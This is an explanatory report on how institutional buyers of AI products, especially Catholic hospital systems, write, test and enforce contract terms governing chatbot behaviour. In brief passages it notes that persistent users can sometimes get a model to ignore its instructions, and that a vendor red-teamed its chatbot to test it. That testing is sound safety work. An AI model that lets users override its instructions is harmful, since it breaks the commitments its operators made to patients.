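# Large Institutional Buyers and the Behaviour of AI Products: Procurement Terms, Leverage and Audit

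## Who the buyers are and what they buy

Procurement is how an organisation chooses and contracts with outside suppliers of goods or services. Hospital systems, school networks, governments and large companies buy AI products this way, and some of them use the contract to specify how the product behaves, such as what a chatbot may tell a patient or when it must refer a pupil to an adult. A contract term about what an AI product says or does is a behavioural requirement. Purchasing departments have long known how to write and check terms on price, data, security and uptime, but it is much less clear whether buyers can enforce behavioural requirements.

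### One purchase and the companies behind it

Bon Secours Mercy Health, a Catholic hospital system in the United States, offers patients a chatbot called Catherine. People describe their hip, knee or back pain, and Catherine explains treatment options and points them to local care. When it announced the launch in Richmond, Virginia, Bon Secours credited a partnership between Brado, an outside technology firm, and Accrete Health Partners, the hospital system's own digital innovation company. Brado launched another version for people caring for someone with dementia. In a joint talk, *Patient-Led Marketing*, a marketing executive of the hospital system and Brado's chief strategy officer counted 2,400 conversations with possible orthopaedic patients and 1,039 "connections to care" (Warner and Glastetter, 2025).

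Bon Secours did not say in its announcement whose model produces Catherine's replies. This matters because few hospitals, or the firms that sell to them, train their own models. A product like this usually uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and produces text. The company that trains the model is the model developer. An application vendor builds a product on the model and sells it to institutions. A reseller may sell access to another company's model or product, either to vendors or directly to institutions.

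The firm healow, for example, sells patient-communication software to clinics and other health care providers. It builds the software's features on models that OpenAI develops and Microsoft resells through its Azure cloud service. Healow's vice president of technology told Microsoft that the firm works faster because it does not need to build and train a model.

Each of those links is a separate contract, and a contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. The clinic has a contract with healow but not with OpenAI. If it wants the assistant to stop giving some kind of answer, it has to ask healow, which can change the instructions and filters around the model but not the model's training. Buyers try to bind companies further down the chain with a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the same terms into its contracts with its own suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating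 Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of American health care organisations, recommends that hospitals seek flow-downs and a right to reject particular subcontractors. The terms it would pass down cover security and privacy but not behaviour.

Some supply chains are shorter. Vanderbilt Health used an OpenAI model, accessed through Azure, to build its own assistant, which helps patients write clearer messages to their doctors. The hospital is therefore its own application vendor and is responsible for the design. AdventHealth, another hospital system, works with OpenAI directly, according to the health care outlet AJMC (2026). Resellers can also do some of the building. BCN, which sells to British public bodies, will integrate language models into a customer's systems and offers complete customisation, though only "within the framework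 of the Azure Services available".

One vendor may also serve many institutions with the same product. K Health, a clinical AI company, launched its chatbot PatientGPT with Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut and with Novant Health. Atlantic Health is a third customer, according to EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance*. If one hospital gets K Health to promise a change to the chatbot, K Health must either maintain a separate version for that hospital or make the change for every customer.

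### Where the terms come from

In a textbook purchase, the buyer issues a solicitation, a document that describes what it needs and invites vendors to bid. This is the best time to set behavioural requirements, because every bidder sees them before the buyer has committed to any vendor.

In many purchases, someone other than the buyer has already done most of the bargaining. A framework contract fixes terms with a set of suppliers in advance, so that individual public bodies can place orders without running a full competition of their own. BCN, for example, sells through the UK government's G-Cloud framework. A group purchasing organisation negotiates for many hospitals or schools at once and lets its members buy on the terms it obtained. If the negotiators left out a requirement, an individual buyer will find it hard to add it to a single order.

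The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, guidance for procurement teams, makes a similar distinction between products. Teams buying off the shelf can compare the vendor's standard licence with their needs and identify any gaps, while teams buying something customised have the chance to write their requirements into the contract.

Institutions can also acquire AI without buying it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that hospitals taking stock of their software often find that unreviewed updates have added AI features to record systems and medical devices. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises the related question of how local governments can review AI proposals that bypass the usual solicitation, and who inside a government has the capacity and leverage to do it.

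### Data, security and behaviour

The Council's sample contract contains examples of the familiar terms. Its data clause forbids the vendor from training any AI model on the hospital's data without prior written consent, and its security clause requires AES-256 encryption for stored data.

Warner and Glastetter's slide presents Catherine's protocols for medical emergencies, suicide and immediate threats of violence as a selling point. These protocols would be a behavioural requirement if they were rewritten as a duty of the vendor, such as "when a user mentions suicide, the chatbot shall give the crisis line's number and alert staff".

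A chatbot's behaviour is harder to audit than an encryption setting because it depends on what users type, which could be anything. Trevor Berceau, who directs research and development at Epic, the largest vendor of medical records software in the US, told Palmer (2026), in *Hospitals roll out chatbots*, that a test script can cover ordinary software because it has a finite number of combinations, but that Epic had to find another approach for its patient chatbot, Emmie. The company built automated tests and had its developers try to make Emmie do things it should not.

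### Four kinds of buyer

Hospital systems buy note-taking software, image analysis and, more recently, chatbots. Roenker (2026), in *'An Opportunity to Be Transformative'*, reports that about 1,500 outpatient clinicians at Trinity Health, a Catholic system that works in 23 states, use tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Hospitals want accuracy from both note-takers and chatbots, but they also want chatbots to limit the medical guidance they give, and they differ on how much. Vanderbilt's assistant offers no medical advice. PatientGPT asks patients about their symptoms, directs them to an emergency room, urgent care or a doctor's visit, and stops answering questions once it has recommended urgent or emergency care. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* recommends against leaving triage to an unsupervised chatbot.

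Catholic health systems must also consider the US bishops' Ethical and Religious Directives, which set rules for Catholic health care on matters such as contraception and the end of life. Patients ask chatbots about both. Catholic Health World's *Ministry providers can use AI to advance their mission* (2026) reports that Sandra Mackey, Bon Secours Mercy Health's marketing chief, spoke at a Catholic health care meeting of using technology ethically, as a tool guided by Catholic social teaching. Brado's chief executive, on the same panel, said that Catherine discloses that it is not human. This behaviour is much easier to specify than fidelity to Catholic teaching.

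School networks, such as American school districts or English academy trusts, buy tutoring, marking and lesson-planning tools. They want products that keep harmful material away from children and help pupils work through problems without giving them the answers.

Governments get most of their AI tools from outside vendors, as Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in a study of American cities, but they differ on what to ask for. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) summarises the White House guidance as requiring agencies to enforce both rules when they buy language models. Vendors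 whose models break the rules could lose federal contracts, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). In California, an order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2026 instead calls for vendors to certify how they deal with illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

Buyers can use procurement to push for fewer refusals as well as for more caution. The US Department of Defense labelled the model developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company declined to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) contrasts this episode with the California order.

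Large companies buy customer-service agents, coding assistants and hiring tools. They want agents that follow company policy and make no promises the company would have to honour. Some also set rules in their supplier codes of conduct for the AI their suppliers use.

### Why buyers use the contract

Speed is one reason to use purchasing rules. The California order gave state agencies 120 days to produce the new certification requirements, and commentary in Bloomberg Government calls this route faster than legislation and harder to undo than policy. The second claim is doubtful, because the next governor can revoke the order. But even where a legislature has passed no law, vendors who want to sell to the state have to read its purchasing rules.

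A contract can also be far more specific than a statute. Hartford and Vanderbilt can each specify in its contract whether a chatbot should explain a blood test or only help the patient write to the doctor who ordered it, a question no law is likely to settle.

Hospitals also risk being blamed for a chatbot's mistakes. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, told Palmer that the risks for a health system that puts its brand on a chatbot are "much higher" than for a commercial model that answers health questions. The hospital provides the patient's care, so it is accountable to the patient if the chatbot misses an emergency. Vendors meanwhile try to shift risk onto the hospital through one-sided terms. If the contract does not cover the chatbot's behaviour, the hospital may be liable for conduct that it never specified and cannot correct.

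Before chatbots were on sale, *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argued that a government makes policy when it buys a machine-learning system, even if its officials don't realise it. The paper's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate how likely an offender was to commit another crime. The state said that the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that officials had deliberated about this, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the vendor. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies in 23 states, and received both the algorithm and an account of its development from only one jurisdiction.

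Mulligan and Bamberger criticise a "procurement mindset" that treats an AI system as equipment for a task already defined. Purchasing law focuses on price and fair competition among bidders, and it generally lets only a losing bidder challenge the result. They want agencies to treat design choices as policy, with expert deliberation and public participation. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is more hopeful about purchasing and describes it as a regulatory lever that researchers and policymakers had overlooked.

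Behavioural requirements address half of the 2019 complaint, because someone at the agency has now thought about what the system should do and written it down. The public still has no say in it, and a purchasing office can write a requirement that is as poorly considered as a vendor's default.

### Five conditions for a requirement that binds

Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to give no medical advice. Five things have to be true before that wish governs what patients read.

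1. The buyer can state it. "Medical advice" looks clear until a patient asks what a test result means. PatientGPT interprets lab results in plain language and flags possible drug interactions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). One lawyer would call that information and another would call it advice, so the clause has to say which.

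2. The vendor accepts it. This is no formality: the Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some vendors will not sign even the standard agreement on patient privacy that US hospitals ask of their contractors.

3. Somebody can observe compliance. During Hartford's pilot a clinician monitored every conversation, about 400 in all, and K Health's founder said that no safety problems were apparent. By ordinary statistics, no failures in 400 conversations is still compatible with one failure in every 130 or so. Since the wider launch, clinicians have read about 20 conversations a day, chosen at random, while a second AI system reviews all of them.

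4. It survives product updates. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The Council's sample contract gives the hospital 30 days' notice of an update, a test environment, and the right to delay or reject the change. An application vendor can honour that only for as long as the model developer keeps the old model running.

5. A breach costs the vendor something. In the same sample contract, the hospital receives a suggested 5% credit for each 0.1% by which uptime falls short. The clause also sets a minimum for the model's accuracy, and attaches no credit to it.

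## What a contract can require of an AI product's behaviour

A vendor can keep a promise about a product's behaviour only if it controls the part that produces that behaviour. Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot never to tell patients to change the dose of a medicine. The chatbot's replies depend on the model's training, the instructions and filters around the model, the systems the model can access and the staff who check its work. Different companies control these, and some are far easier to change than others.

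### Where behaviour comes from

An LLM first learns from a very large body of text, which the model developer selects. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a model agreement written from the buyer's side, makes this training data the provider's responsibility and states that the customer has "no visibility into or control over its composition" beyond what the provider discloses. To change the data, the developer would have to train a new model, which takes months and a great deal of computing and changes the product for every customer. A hospital therefore can't realistically ask for different data, though it can ask what the data contained.

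The developer then trains the model further on sample answers and judgements of which answers are better. This stage shapes much of what buyers notice, such as when the model refuses and how readily it sends people to a doctor. An application vendor can sometimes add its own round of training, known as fine-tuning, if the developer allows it. Bridge and colleagues distinguish a model that the vendor tunes for all its customers from one tuned for a single customer. Tuning for one customer doesn't change the product for the others, but the vendor has to collect examples, pay for the training, keep a separate model running and repeat the work when it moves to a newer base model.

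The easiest way to change a product's behaviour is to edit its system prompt. The vendor, or sometimes the hospital, adds a line such as "do not advise patients to start, stop or change a medicine". This takes minutes and affects only one customer. Most of the vendor's work is retesting, because a new instruction can alter replies on unrelated subjects. Models follow such instructions most of the time, but a persistent user can sometimes get a model to ignore them.

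A filter is separate software that checks a patient's message before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the patient. The vendor can usually switch one on for a single customer, but has to build it, run it on every message and deal with text it blocks by mistake. For example, a filter that blocks doses may also stop the chatbot from repeating the label on the patient's own prescription. The model developer may run filters too, and an application vendor often can't turn those off, which matters to buyers who want fewer refusals.

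Limits on tools and data are firmer. If the chatbot has no connection to the prescribing system, it can't change a prescription, whatever anyone types, though it can still give bad advice. The hospital usually controls this access because the records are its own, and removing it does the vendor little harm unless the product depends on it.

Finally, staff can check the product's work. Hospital staff, for example, might approve every draft before a patient sees it. The vendor pays once to build the approval screen, which it can offer to one customer as a setting, while the hospital pays for staff time as long as it uses the product. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that such controls can exist formally but be unusable in practice, because the interface is poor or staff have too little time.

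An application vendor can promise one hospital a prompt, a filter, a set of permissions or an approval screen, but not a change in the base model's training.

### Kinds of term, and what breaks them

Buyers can choose among at least seven kinds of term, and what counts as a breach differs for each.

| Kind of term | Example | The vendor is in breach if |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an output | The chatbot shall not tell a patient to change a dose | the chatbot does so once |
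| Measured threshold | The chatbot shall miss at most 1% of emergencies on an agreed test | it misses more than 1% on that test |
| Process duty | The vendor's clinicians shall review 100 conversations a week | they review fewer, whatever the conversations contain |
| Attestation | The vendor states that it has tested the chatbot in Spanish | the statement was false when the vendor signed it |
| Reasonable efforts | The vendor shall use reasonable efforts to prevent harmful advice | it did less than a competent vendor would have done |
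| Notice of model changes | The vendor shall give 30 days' notice of a new model | it makes the change without notice |
| Right to pin or roll back | The hospital may stay on, or return to, a version it has tested | it moves the hospital off that version, or cannot restore it |

Bans and thresholds apply to the chatbot's replies. A vendor can carry out every review it promised, or sign a true attestation, while its chatbot gives dreadful advice. Process duties, such as reviews, are still useful because a buyer can check them easily and they can address harms too rare to measure. "Reasonable efforts" is the weakest wording for a buyer because, to prove a breach, the hospital has to show what a competent vendor would have done, and the vendor holds most of the records of what it actually did.

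Vendors tend to push buyers towards the softer kinds of requirement. *New GenAI Warranties and Disclaimers*, drafting advice from the law firm Vorys, says that customers who want firm performance warranties will need to compromise, for example by accepting procedures "designed to" attain accuracy. Under this wording the vendor has to follow a process rather than meet an accuracy threshold, and the buyer may not notice the difference.

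What a supplier must disclose under a notice term depends on how the contract defines a change. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies, define a "substantial modification" as one that the supplier's initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the product's intended purpose. The supplier must then update its documentation and repeat its assessment. But a supplier that replaces the underlying model and believes the product still complies can conclude that it has made no substantial modification, and the buyer would have to test the product to show otherwise. A safer term lists the changes that require notice, such as a new model, system prompt, filter or tool.

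The Council on Criminal Justice (2026) takes this broader approach in its contract advice to justice agencies, recommending notice of any system change, new validation after updates and a right to refuse updates that change the product's risk profile. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist* for hospitals includes customer approval of significant changes to the algorithm and notice when performance declines. Notice of updates alone would miss some declines, since a product can get worse without any update if patients start asking different things.

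Pinning a model preserves its faults as well as its strengths, and if the contract pins only the model, the vendor can still rewrite the system prompt. Bridge and colleagues list version pinning and an accuracy warranty under "Possible Future Issues", which suggests that neither is routine yet.

### The objection that outputs are probabilistic

Vendors argue that nobody can guarantee a particular answer from an LLM, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Their standard contracts are consistent with this argument. The outlet Reworked reports that every major enterprise AI provider disclaims warranties on the accuracy of outputs, and OpenAI supplies its services "as is". Epstein Becker Green reports that most AI vendors do the same, and regards this as a serious risk in clinical use.

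Vendors have a sound statistical reason to object to absolute bans. Suppose a chatbot gives forbidden advice about doses in one conversation out of 10,000, and a hospital's patients hold 50,000 conversations a year. The hospital should expect about five breaches a year, and a vendor that signed an absolute ban would have less than a 1% chance of completing a year without breaching it.

A vendor can make promises about a product that sometimes fails, just as software vendors routinely promise 99.9% uptime. The law firm Wiggin (2025) advises buyers to use thresholds instead of one-off pass/fail tests because identical inputs can produce different results. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, proposes tying warranties to performance metrics, with retraining or service credits when the product falls short.

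Mack's figures also give some reason to doubt that randomness is the whole explanation. In a sample from TermScout, a company that certifies technology contracts, 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally. The vendor writes the documentation, so it could publish an error rate there and warrant that. One company's sample is a rough guide, but many AI vendors seem to decline to make even promises whose content they control.

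The harder part of the objection is that an error rate depends on what users type, whereas uptime means much the same for every customer. A vendor that promises its product will miss no more than 1% of emergencies can't know whether patients will write "crushing chest pain" or "feel funny, arm hurts". The parties can get round this by agreeing an error rate on a fixed set of test conversations. The vendor then knows what it has promised, but the promise protects the hospital's patients only as far as the test conversations resemble their own.

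Exceptions can also make a threshold meaningless. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), which covers vendors that use AI to produce work such as code or reports, finds that sophisticated customers increasingly seek measurable accuracy standards, while vendors seek exceptions for customer inputs, modifications and misuse. It suggests that the vendor carry the risk of producing the work and the customer the risk of using it. That division makes sense when a financial model goes wrong because the customer supplied bad data. But every reply from a patient chatbot responds to something a patient typed, so an exception for "customer inputs" could excuse nearly any failure. The contract should state that vague and misspelt messages from patients count as normal use.

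### Rewriting "the assistant must be safe for patients"

"Safe" is even vaguer than "medical advice". It might mean that the assistant recognises emergencies, gives no wrong doses, responds properly to talk of suicide or avoids frightening people who are well. Each of these needs its own term. For emergencies, a hospital could write something like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

A hospital's contract can require the assistant in its patient portal to tell patients to call 911 or go to an emergency department in its next reply after they describe symptoms that the hospital's triage protocol classes as an emergency. The term covers replies to adults who write in English or Spanish, including unclear and misspelt messages. The hospital must write 400 test conversations that describe emergencies and 400 that do not. The vendor must receive separate examples of each kind but must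 not see the test conversations. The hospital must run each conversation three times, and a conversation fails if any reply is wrong. The assistant passes if at most 4 of the emergency conversations and at most 40 of the others fail. Each party must appoint one emergency clinician to mark the replies without knowing which version produced them, and the two must choose a third clinician to settle disagreements. The hospital must run the test before launch and every six months, and may run it whenever the vendor changes the model, system prompt, filters or connected tools. If the assistant fails, the vendor must within 24 hours restore the last version that passed, or suspend the assistant if none has, and the hospital may withhold fees until a version passes.

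The 400 ordinary conversations stop the vendor from passing with an assistant that sends everybody to the emergency department. The three runs account for randomness in the assistant's replies, but they also make the standard stricter than it looks. If each reply independently has a probability p of being wrong, a conversation fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is roughly 3p when p is small. To keep failures at 1% of emergency conversations, the assistant can get only about one reply in 300 wrong. As in Hartford's pilot, 400 cases give only a rough estimate of such a rate.

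The term leaves the method to the vendor, which might rewrite the system prompt, add a filter that detects warning signs, or do both. An application vendor can make these changes without the model developer's help. Restoring an old version depends on the developer, so the vendor should check whether it will be possible before signing.

Some hospitals will dislike writing down a threshold of four misses in 400, because it puts on record that they will accept an assistant that misses some emergencies. Their lawyers may prefer the vague sentence, although the assistant will miss some emergencies under either wording. The hospital can add a duty to report and correct every discovered miss, and can state that passing the test is no defence if a patient is harmed.

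The term also requires a lot of work from clinicians, who have to write 800 conversations and mark 2,400 replies to test one kind of safety, then write new conversations once the vendor has learned the old ones. A large hospital system could manage this, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

### What the published templates provide

The best-known templates for such terms differ in how much they address behaviour, and a buyer using any of them still has to choose the numbers.

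The engineering standards body IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3119, a 177-page standard for buying commercial AI products. It sets out a procedure for the buyer in six processes, which IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists as problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Gisele Waters, who chaired its development, told NASPO (2025), an association of state procurement officials, that the standard includes more than 26 tools. A buyer could follow all six processes and still sign a contract with no behavioural requirement. The standard usefully has buyers evaluate the vendor separately from the product, since a company with excellent policies can sell a poor chatbot.

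The Open Contracting Partnership directs readers to clauses that others have drafted, including the European ones. It recommends short, clear contracts and warns that unrealistic demands on accuracy can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail. Its *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* includes the vendor's strategy for dealing with hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, among the criteria for judging bids. That strategy binds nobody until the buyer copies it into the contract. In a separate handout, the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises buyers to tie payment to tested functionality and to set targets for uptime, defects and response times, with penalties. The defect target becomes a behavioural requirement if the contract defines a wrong answer as a defect. Otherwise, a vendor will probably read "defect" as a crash or a broken button.

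Abbasi and colleagues deal more directly with how a product acts, or at least with how people work with it. The five dimensions of their taxonomy are transparency and explainability, human oversight and control, user competence and cognitive load, accountability and traceability, and adaptivity and behavioural predictability. They turn each principle into a requirement, and then into a clause that sets a mandatory minimum, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition the product must meet before the buyer accepts it. In their example, a public case-handling system must let an official override any AI recommendation and must log both the recommendation and the final decision.

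The requirements for explanations, overrides and stable behaviour after updates concern what the product does, while those for staff training and certification don't, and logs only provide evidence about behaviour. The override clause applies only after the system makes a recommendation, so a vendor could satisfy it with a system whose recommendations are usually wrong. The taxonomy is also conceptual; it was derived from the literature, with empirical validation left to later work.

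The European Commission's clauses come closest to a contract that a buyer could use, although the Commission calls them a working document and not its official position. Several of them concern behaviour, and they allow for a product that is probabilistic. Before delivery the supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. Staff must be able to override an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep complying until the contract ends.

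Much of the rest is paperwork, such as technical documentation, instructions for use and a quality management system with twelve elements. In the conformity assessment, the supplier checks that its quality system is in order, that its technical documentation shows compliance and that its development process matches the documentation. None of these checks requires running the product. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The light version, for lower-risk systems, omits the conformity assessment and the audit section, according to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement*.

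The EU model clauses leave the required accuracy to an annex that contains only a heading and the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, therefore calls the accuracy article an "empty shell". He expects buyers to fill the annex by citing technical standards, negotiating with the vendor or asking bidders to propose their own figures, and he thinks that in each case the buyer would be following rules set by someone else. He adds that the few buyers able to write good annexes would hardly need the template.

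Sanchez-Graells is right that the template omits the hardest part, but no drafter in Brussels could have set one figure that suited both a benefits calculator and a triage chatbot. He is also too pessimistic about asking bidders for figures. If three vendors each propose a failure rate and the buyer runs the same test on all three products, the buyer learns what the market can deliver before it commits. This works only if the buyer is able to run that test. To improve the template, Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of developed options for each annex, which would let a small hospital start from a term on emergencies that a larger one had already written and tried.

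## Religious health care directives as requirements on AI products

A Catholic hospital that has to fill in an empty annex can start from the US bishops' Ethical and Religious Directives (ERDs), which its doctors and nurses already work under. The bishops wrote these rules for people, who can ask an ethicist what a rule means, so someone has to turn them into terms about what a product says and does before a vendor can follow them.

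### Who issues the directives and whom they bind

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) approved the seventh edition of its *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* in November 2025. The edition contains 77 numbered directives in six parts, which cover social responsibility, pastoral care, the relationship between professionals and patients, the beginning of life, serious illness and dying, and collaboration with other health care organisations.

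The conference recommends the text to each diocesan bishop, who implements it and has the final say on its interpretation. Directive 5 requires Catholic health care services to adopt the rules as policy, teach them to staff, and make adherence a condition of employment and of medical privileges (a doctor's permission to practise there). Neither Directive 5 nor Directive 9, which repeats the duty for employees, mentions suppliers. A software vendor has no job or privileges to lose, so the hospital can bind it only by contract.

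Catholic hospitals already put such requirements in their contracts with people. In the sample clauses in *Ethical and Religious Directives*, from Law Insider's database of contract language, trainee doctors promise not to perform any procedure that violates the ERDs, "as amended from time to time" and as interpreted locally. A trainee can work under a standard that changes, but a vendor would have to write new instructions and retest the product after each new edition or interpretation. The vendor would also be promising to meet a standard that someone outside the contract can change. It would do better to ask the hospital for a dated list of what the product must and must not do.

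Large systems also answer to more than one bishop. Under Directive 69, which covers collaborations that cross diocesan borders, each bishop must approve the arrangement locally, and all of them should seek a consensus. If two bishops in the 23 states where Trinity Health works disagreed about what a chatbot may tell patients, the vendor would have to maintain and test two system prompts.

### AI in the seventh edition

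No directive mentions AI, but footnote 17 says that "Technology, including Artificial Intelligence, can never replace the human relationship" between professional and patient. The footnote refers readers to *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, which a later footnote also cites on privacy.

Footnote 17 would make a poor contract term because no one could show that a vendor had breached it, but it does give a hospital grounds for more specific terms. The hospital could require a chatbot to identify itself as an AI, offer a staff member whenever a patient asks for one, and never deliver a serious diagnosis before a clinician has spoken to the patient.

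### The directives that bear on software

Most hospital software does not involve the disputed subjects. Becket Gremmels, who heads theology and ethics at CommonSpirit Health, a large Catholic system, described one such tool at a conference in March 2026. It reviews patients' charts and drafts letters challenging insurers' refusals to pay, and it handles 3,500 claims a week, compared with 30 to 50 for a person, according to Catholic Health World's *'AI must have ethical inspiration'* (2026). The ERDs matter much more for products that inform patients about treatment or steer them towards it, such as chatbots, booking assistants and tools that draft consent forms.

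Directive 24 concerns advance directives, the instructions people leave for their care in case they can no longer decide for themselves. A Catholic hospital must tell patients about their rights under state law, but it will not honour an instruction that contradicts Catholic teaching, and it should explain why. A chatbot that helps patients complete an advance directive therefore has to describe the law accurately and warn them that the hospital will not follow certain instructions.

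Directive 26, on consent, requires that patients receive all reasonable information about a proposed treatment, including its risks and cost, and the same information about "any reasonable and morally legitimate alternatives". The words "morally legitimate" narrow the list of alternatives. An LLM trained on ordinary medical text will probably offer the alternatives that ordinary medicine recognises, so a hospital that wants the narrower list has to instruct the product to give it.

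Directive 27 bars health care professionals from referring a patient to someone else to obtain an intervention that Catholic teaching rules out. If the patient has independently chosen another professional or facility and asks for a transfer, however, the professionals should help make the transfer safe while avoiding immoral cooperation.

Three directives in Part Six concern arrangements with outside organisations. Under Directive 73, before a Catholic institution affiliates with a health care entity that permits immoral procedures, it must ensure that its own staff will not assist in them, make referrals for them or benefit from the revenue. Directive 74 requires whatever comes under the institution's control to operate in full accord with Church teaching. Under Directive 72, the Catholic party must periodically assess whether the agreement is working consistently with that teaching. If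 Part Six applies to software, a Catholic hospital has a religious duty to keep checking its chatbot after launch, regardless of the contract.

### Cooperation in wrongdoing

Part Six relies on a distinction between formal and material cooperation in someone else's wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal if the cooperator shares the wrongdoer's intention or takes a direct part in the act, even as a means to some other end. Authorising the act, prescribing it or giving specific directions for carrying it out all count as formal cooperation, which is always wrong. Cooperation is material if the cooperator does neither but still contributes causally, in a way that is not essential to the act. For example, an electricity company that supplies a sterilisation clinic cooperates materially, whereas a doctor who orders the operation cooperates formally.

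Material cooperation can be justified. The bishops list several factors, including how much the contribution helps cause the wrong, how serious the wrong is and how much good the cooperation protects. They accept that people may legitimately disagree about a given case. But Directive 70 rules out any "immediate" material cooperation in intrinsically immoral acts such as abortion, euthanasia, assisted suicide and direct sterilisation. Leaders must also consider scandal, which here means leading other people to do wrong, for instance by making them think the Church approves.

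It is unclear whether any of this applies to a software vendor. The title of Part Six refers to "Other Health Care Organizations and Providers", and a company that only writes software is neither. A vendor that also employs clinicians to treat patients is a provider, so Part Six covers it directly.

Suppose a vendor sells the same booking assistant to a Catholic hospital and to a secular hospital that uses it to schedule sterilisations. The Catholic hospital's fees help keep the vendor in business. This looks like justified material cooperation under the bishops' own factors, because buying software is a neutral act, the fees make little difference to whether the sterilisations happen, and the Catholic hospital's patients benefit. A stricter view would make it hard for a Catholic hospital to buy medical records software, or even beds.

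If the assistant books one of the Catholic hospital's own patients for a sterilisation elsewhere, however, the hospital has made a referral through a product that it runs under its own name. The hospital should treat such referrals as its own, because it adopted the ERDs as its policy and Directive 74 applies to "any kind of collaboration" in which something comes under its control. This holds even though Directive 27 binds "health care professionals" and a vendor might argue that software is not a professional.

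At least one Catholic body already applies the cooperation principles to AI vendors. Catholic Charities USA's *An Artificial Intelligence Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities* (2026) lists those principles among the resources for vetting outside partners. The guide is written for charities, not hospitals, and does not claim to be prescriptive. Many of its questions are about the company behind the product, such as whether its owners deride Catholicism, want to merge humans with machines or believe that AI may become conscious. These questions may help a buyer choose a vendor, but they do not specify how the product must behave.

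### A patient asks about sterilisation

A woman who is seven months pregnant might ask her Catholic hospital's chatbot whether the surgeon can tie her tubes during her caesarean. Directive 53 prohibits direct sterilisation in a Catholic institution.

The chatbot may tell a patient that the hospital does not perform tubal ligations because of Catholic policy. The bishops recommend a similar explanation when a survivor of sexual assault requests a drug that would end a pregnancy. It is less certain whether the chatbot may also describe the operation. Directive 52 forbids institutions to "promote or condone" contraceptive practices, and on an ordinary reading a plain account of how tubal ligation works does neither. A strict bishop might disagree, so the hospital should settle the point before anyone writes the system prompt.

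The chatbot is not allowed to book her an appointment with an outside surgeon, message that surgeon or recommend a clinic. Other replies are harder to classify. For example, the chatbot might tell her that other hospitals offer the operation and that her insurer can tell her which ones. It would not have named a provider or arranged anything, but it would have helped her get the operation. Ethicists could disagree about whether that is a referral, and an LLM will readily produce such replies unless its instructions rule them out, so the contract has to specify whether they are allowed.

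If she answers that she has already chosen a particular hospital, the second half of Directive 27 applies, and the chatbot should explain how to move her records or pass her to someone who can. The right reply therefore depends on who named the other hospital first. Single questions can't test this, so the test conversations need several turns, and in some of them the patient should try to get a recommendation by guessing hospital names.

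Enforcing these rules would involve several layers of the product. Tool permissions can enforce the ban on arranging anything, as long as the booking system does not offer outside surgeons. The system prompt has to govern the wording of replies, preferably with a short explanation approved by the hospital's ethicist. The hospital should also agree with the vendor on how many replies in a test may name a clinic.

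A keyword filter would be a bad choice because it could block parents asking how to sterilise bottles. Directive 53 also permits procedures that cause sterility when they directly treat a serious illness and no simpler treatment is available, so a woman with cancer of the womb must be able to ask about a hysterectomy. A patient who has a fever after a sterilisation at another hospital needs urgent advice, which a blocked message would delay.

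### A patient asks about assisted dying

Some American states allow doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients who request them. Directive 59 forbids Catholic institutions from condoning or taking part in euthanasia or assisted suicide "in any way". Staff should instead offer the patient loving care, psychological and spiritual support, and pain relief. The hospital's chatbot can tell the patient that the hospital does not take part and offer to connect them with the palliative care team or a chaplain. It must not look for a willing doctor or help with the request form.

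These messages are harder to classify than questions about sterilisation. A cancer patient who types "I want this to be over" may be asking about the law, begging for better pain relief or considering suicide that night. The crisis protocol has to come first, and a person should take over soon afterwards. Under Directive 60, professionals should try to dissuade patients who intend to die by refusing food and drink, while respecting their freedom. Leaving that conversation to a chatbot would be hard to reconcile with footnote 17.

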